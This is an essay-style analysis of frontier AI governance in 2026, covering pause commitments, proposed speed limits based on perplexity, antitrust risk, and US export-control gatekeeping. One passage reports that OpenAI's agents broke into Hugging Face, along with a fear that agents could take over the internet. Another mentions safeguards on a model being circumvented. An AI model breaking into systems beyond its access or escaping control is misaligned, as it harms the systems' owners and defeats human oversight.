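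The same lag limits how long a signatory can stop training before others catch up. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the pause OpenAI announced in August 2026 lasted two weeks for models it intended to release. That is about a sixth of a three-month lead. A complete six-month stop would have used up the lead if developers of open-weight models had kept their pace, and rivals with closed models would have overtaken OpenAI sooner.

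This is the best argument for exit clauses, but it applies mainly to long pauses. It gives a company little reason to skip safeguards that take days or weeks, such as an outside test or a system card published on time. For example, Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for a month with little risk of losing its place to a careless rival.

### Publicity, customers, verification and law

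Publicity worked best when a promise had a deadline and a visible result. Anyone could see in February 2025 which companies had published a framework, and METR and the Midas Project kept lists. Publicity did much less to improve the frameworks, since even a weak one fulfils the promise to publish. It also works only if a company cares about its reputation for safety. Anthropic, which cares more than most, still dropped its implied promise to pause and accepted the resulting criticism.

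Customers reward promises that help them choose or use a product. That is probably why all 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues described their models' abilities, and why so few described how they protect their weights. A customer loses nothing directly when somebody steals a developer's weights, so customers are unlikely to enforce a promise to protect them.

Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues consider the commitments' main design flaw. Few companies check themselves thoroughly either. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe enough. Even a government that knows about a broken promise may be unable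 to do much. By April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Some of these promises have begun to carry legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must submit a framework to EU officials. These requirements make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether. But the fine is small, at most about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 pace. A vague framework is also hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

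Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of California and the EU, while its *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices the law doesn't require. Separating them may let a company keep ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it misses one. It could also leave the most demanding promises, including any promise to stop, in the document that courts won't enforce.

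## Could rivals agree on limits, or must governments decide?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. If every leading developer accepted the same limit at the same time, none would need that condition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In the autumn, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist each proposed a way for rivals to slow down together.

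### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He now supports slowing down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

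Training would continue under his plan, but companies would take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
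2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. In June he had already called for the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

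Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone. It told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This fits the plan, which relies on coordination, but it means nothing slows down until someone else agrees.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. China Daily, a state newspaper, replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This is a fair objection to the second step on its own, since Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Amodei's third step is meant to address it, although he also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China. The two governments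 have since moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### A limit based on perplexity

Companies that want to limit progress have to agree on how to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

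To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average −ln p across the tokens to get the log-perplexity, and raise e to that power. A lower score is better. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Its perplexity would be about 2.15, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

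OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. The table's third column converts the scores into an average probability (a geometric mean), assuming, as is usual, that they use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
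| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

OpenAI's scores are now below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared norms for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them, whether inside the company or after release. He named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out.

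Pachocki admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody could say in advance which abilities would appear at a score of 0.76, and he does not know what will appear at 0.70. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small drop in the score could accompany a large gain in ability, so a limit that looks cautious on today's scale might come too late.

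The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. This is a serious flaw in a speed limit, which is why Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

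Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.8, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and its model scores 1.0. Multiplying score by token count gives 200 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem. Microsoft could already make a direct comparison because it divides text as OpenAI does and has access to OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers would need a common test and would have to keep its text out of their training data, or scores could improve without the models improving.

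### Giving up a secret to make a deal possible

Rivals can't agree to limit their internal pretraining metrics if each company keeps them hidden. Developers usually guard these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

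OpenAI gave up less than this might suggest, because its rivals learned how fast its pretraining had improved but not what had improved it. This kind of openness should still make restraint easier, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race. But published scores aren't enough, since a company could publish an old model's scores and keep quiet about a better model. Evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could check for this, so his first step would make Pachocki's limit much more credible.

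Anthropic has not published comparable figures. It prefers to track what models can do, though Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He also suspects that securities law is keeping it from publishing the figures. Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock-market debut, and shareholders could ask why such an important number was missing from the prospectus. If he is right, securities law is delaying a safety agreement, at least for a few weeks.

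### When is an agreement illegal?

Competitors who agree to hold back products usually do so to raise prices. US antitrust law is therefore suspicious of such agreements even when the companies give a good reason. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that limits on output can include limits on developing products or making them available.

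Many possible release norms come close to that description. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that none of them would publish weights, or that the public must wait 90 days for any model with strong hacking skills, they would limit what customers can get. If they agreed to publish system cards in the same format, customers would lose nothing, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Joint safety tests and shared findings about dangerous behaviour should also carry fairly little legal risk, although Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter companies from useful cooperation.

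Felstead's 2026 article examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to the scheme.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
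|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| A statute requires every company to stop | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

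To be effective, a pause would need firm commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties, but in court these would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies may not be able to rely on safety as a defence. When an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, which gives its lawyers enough reason to advise against joining a pause.

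### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them.

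Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also point to the employees' July statement, which described intense pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when nobody has specified a limit. Anthropic and Google both released new flagship models in November, which companies that had agreed to hold back would be unlikely to do. But the case could discourage them from making a real agreement. If they adopted a limit like Pachocki's, future plaintiffs would have written evidence of an agreement to show the court.

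Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government mediate between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law, and OpenAI has said it will build voluntary standards "with or without government support". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI means agreeing on tests and Amodei means agreeing on limits. OpenAI and Microsoft published comparable scores without a waiver, and companies can probably agree on how to run a test, but promising each other to stop at a certain score is much riskier.

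Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to cover ordinary collusion. In an earlier article for Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, he proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help, but it would not stop state governments or private customers from suing. Only Congress could remove most of that risk, by requiring companies to stop at a specified threshold.

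### The US government as gatekeeper

While companies argued about what they could lawfully agree on, the US government began to influence releases directly, starting with voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do so, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the tests, has no power to block a model.

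On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, explains that the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. A model may earn most of its money in its first six months, so a 90-day wait could have taken up half of that period, while a 30-day wait takes up about a sixth. The developer loses less if it uses the wait for its own tests.

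The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to defend important systems.

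The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument, saying other available models could already do what the researchers had got Fable to do. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell which side judged the risk better.

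Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer can't tell from them what the government will require.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The government approved a general release on 8 July.

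The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. That is a reasonable description of June and July, when one company had just lost its best products and another waited for permission. How things have worked since is less clear, because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether companies may share models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. But the secrecy is not in dispute, and because of it the public cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon needed official approval.

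The Atlantic Council recommends that Congress make the rules public and limit emergency powers. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. Congressional committees would receive the evidence for an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. Under these rules, officials could still have acted quickly in June, but they would have had to put their reasons in writing.

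### Europe and China

The EU has a similar power with a published legal basis. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can examine a general-purpose model and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Providers don't need a licence to release a model, so the Commission will often act after the model is on the market. Intervening at that stage can work if the model is behind an API, but it is too late if the weights have been published.

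China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using a model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The effect on future open-weight models will depend on how officials use those licences. The draft can't affect the DeepSeek and Kimi models that people abroad have already downloaded.

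### Does free speech protect a release?

The First Amendment makes American courts very reluctant to let officials block speech in advance. Whether the amendment protects model weights is an open question. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, because people can read source code to learn how a program works.

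Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write but not the weights. Engineers discuss algorithms and teach them to students, but nobody communicates an idea by reciting the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to treat object code as speech, but that case does not bind future courts. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. If judges agreed, the government would need very strong reasons for any restriction.

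Mark and Scher think that requiring approval before a release would probably survive in court even if weights counted as speech, provided Congress had authorised it and the procedure protected developers. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The law would therefore give the most protection to research papers and the least to weights, which roughly matches the priorities of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019.

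Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously, so the paper may be somewhat optimistic about restrictions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly suggests that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not courts turn out to require them. The arrangements of summer 2026 would be a poor model because their criteria were unpublished. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

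### Norms or state control?

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous knowledge secret without a law. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The voluntary norm worked because the physicists were few, feared the same enemy and had nothing to sell. AI companies have strong commercial interests, and some of their closest rivals are in a country that their own government treats as an adversary.

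Unlike a norm, a government can stop a developer that disagrees. In the earlier example, there was a 41% chance that at least one of five developers would release a harmful model. If they also needed approval from a regulator that, like each developer, was wrong 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 4%. But the regulator would also block 10% of harmless models, which are almost never held back when any one of the five developers can release them. State control therefore makes much more sense for the few abilities that could do enormous harm than as a general condition of releasing a model.

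The example assumes a regulator as competent as the developers. According to the Atlantic Council, CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It was Amazon's researchers who found the way around Fable's safeguards. But governments have secret intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and officials could test models together with outside experts. The shortage of expertise is therefore a better argument for funding CAISI than for leaving every decision to developers.

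Voters and courts can hold a government to account only if they know what it did and why. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. The June case already shows why secrecy makes people suspicious. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was fighting the label in court when the Commerce Department shut off its models. The department may have acted purely on the evidence, but it can't show that without published criteria.

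Some secrecy would still be useful. Developers could report their perplexity scores to CAISI in confidence, without revealing them to rivals or raising the antitrust problem of competitors exchanging plans. The public would then have to trust CAISI's account of the scores. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may share less if their disclosures can trigger a restriction, so a law would have to require certain reports rather than rely on voluntary disclosure.

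Unpublished rules hurt smaller developers most. Anthropic and OpenAI can negotiate with cabinet officials, but a new company may not know its model is covered. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or abilities, so developers know whether they face a review. A perplexity limit would favor companies that are behind. Microsoft, at 0.819, could make a lot of progress before reaching a limit of 0.70, while OpenAI would reach it much sooner. Leaders who accept such a limit let others catch up, so the proposal is less self-serving than a ban on open weights. However, it would also keep others from overtaking them.

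An American law would not bind developers in China, so a long mandatory pause could use up the US lead just as a voluntary one could. A limit lasting years would need China's agreement and a way to check training runs in both countries. So far, the two governments have gone no further than a hotline.
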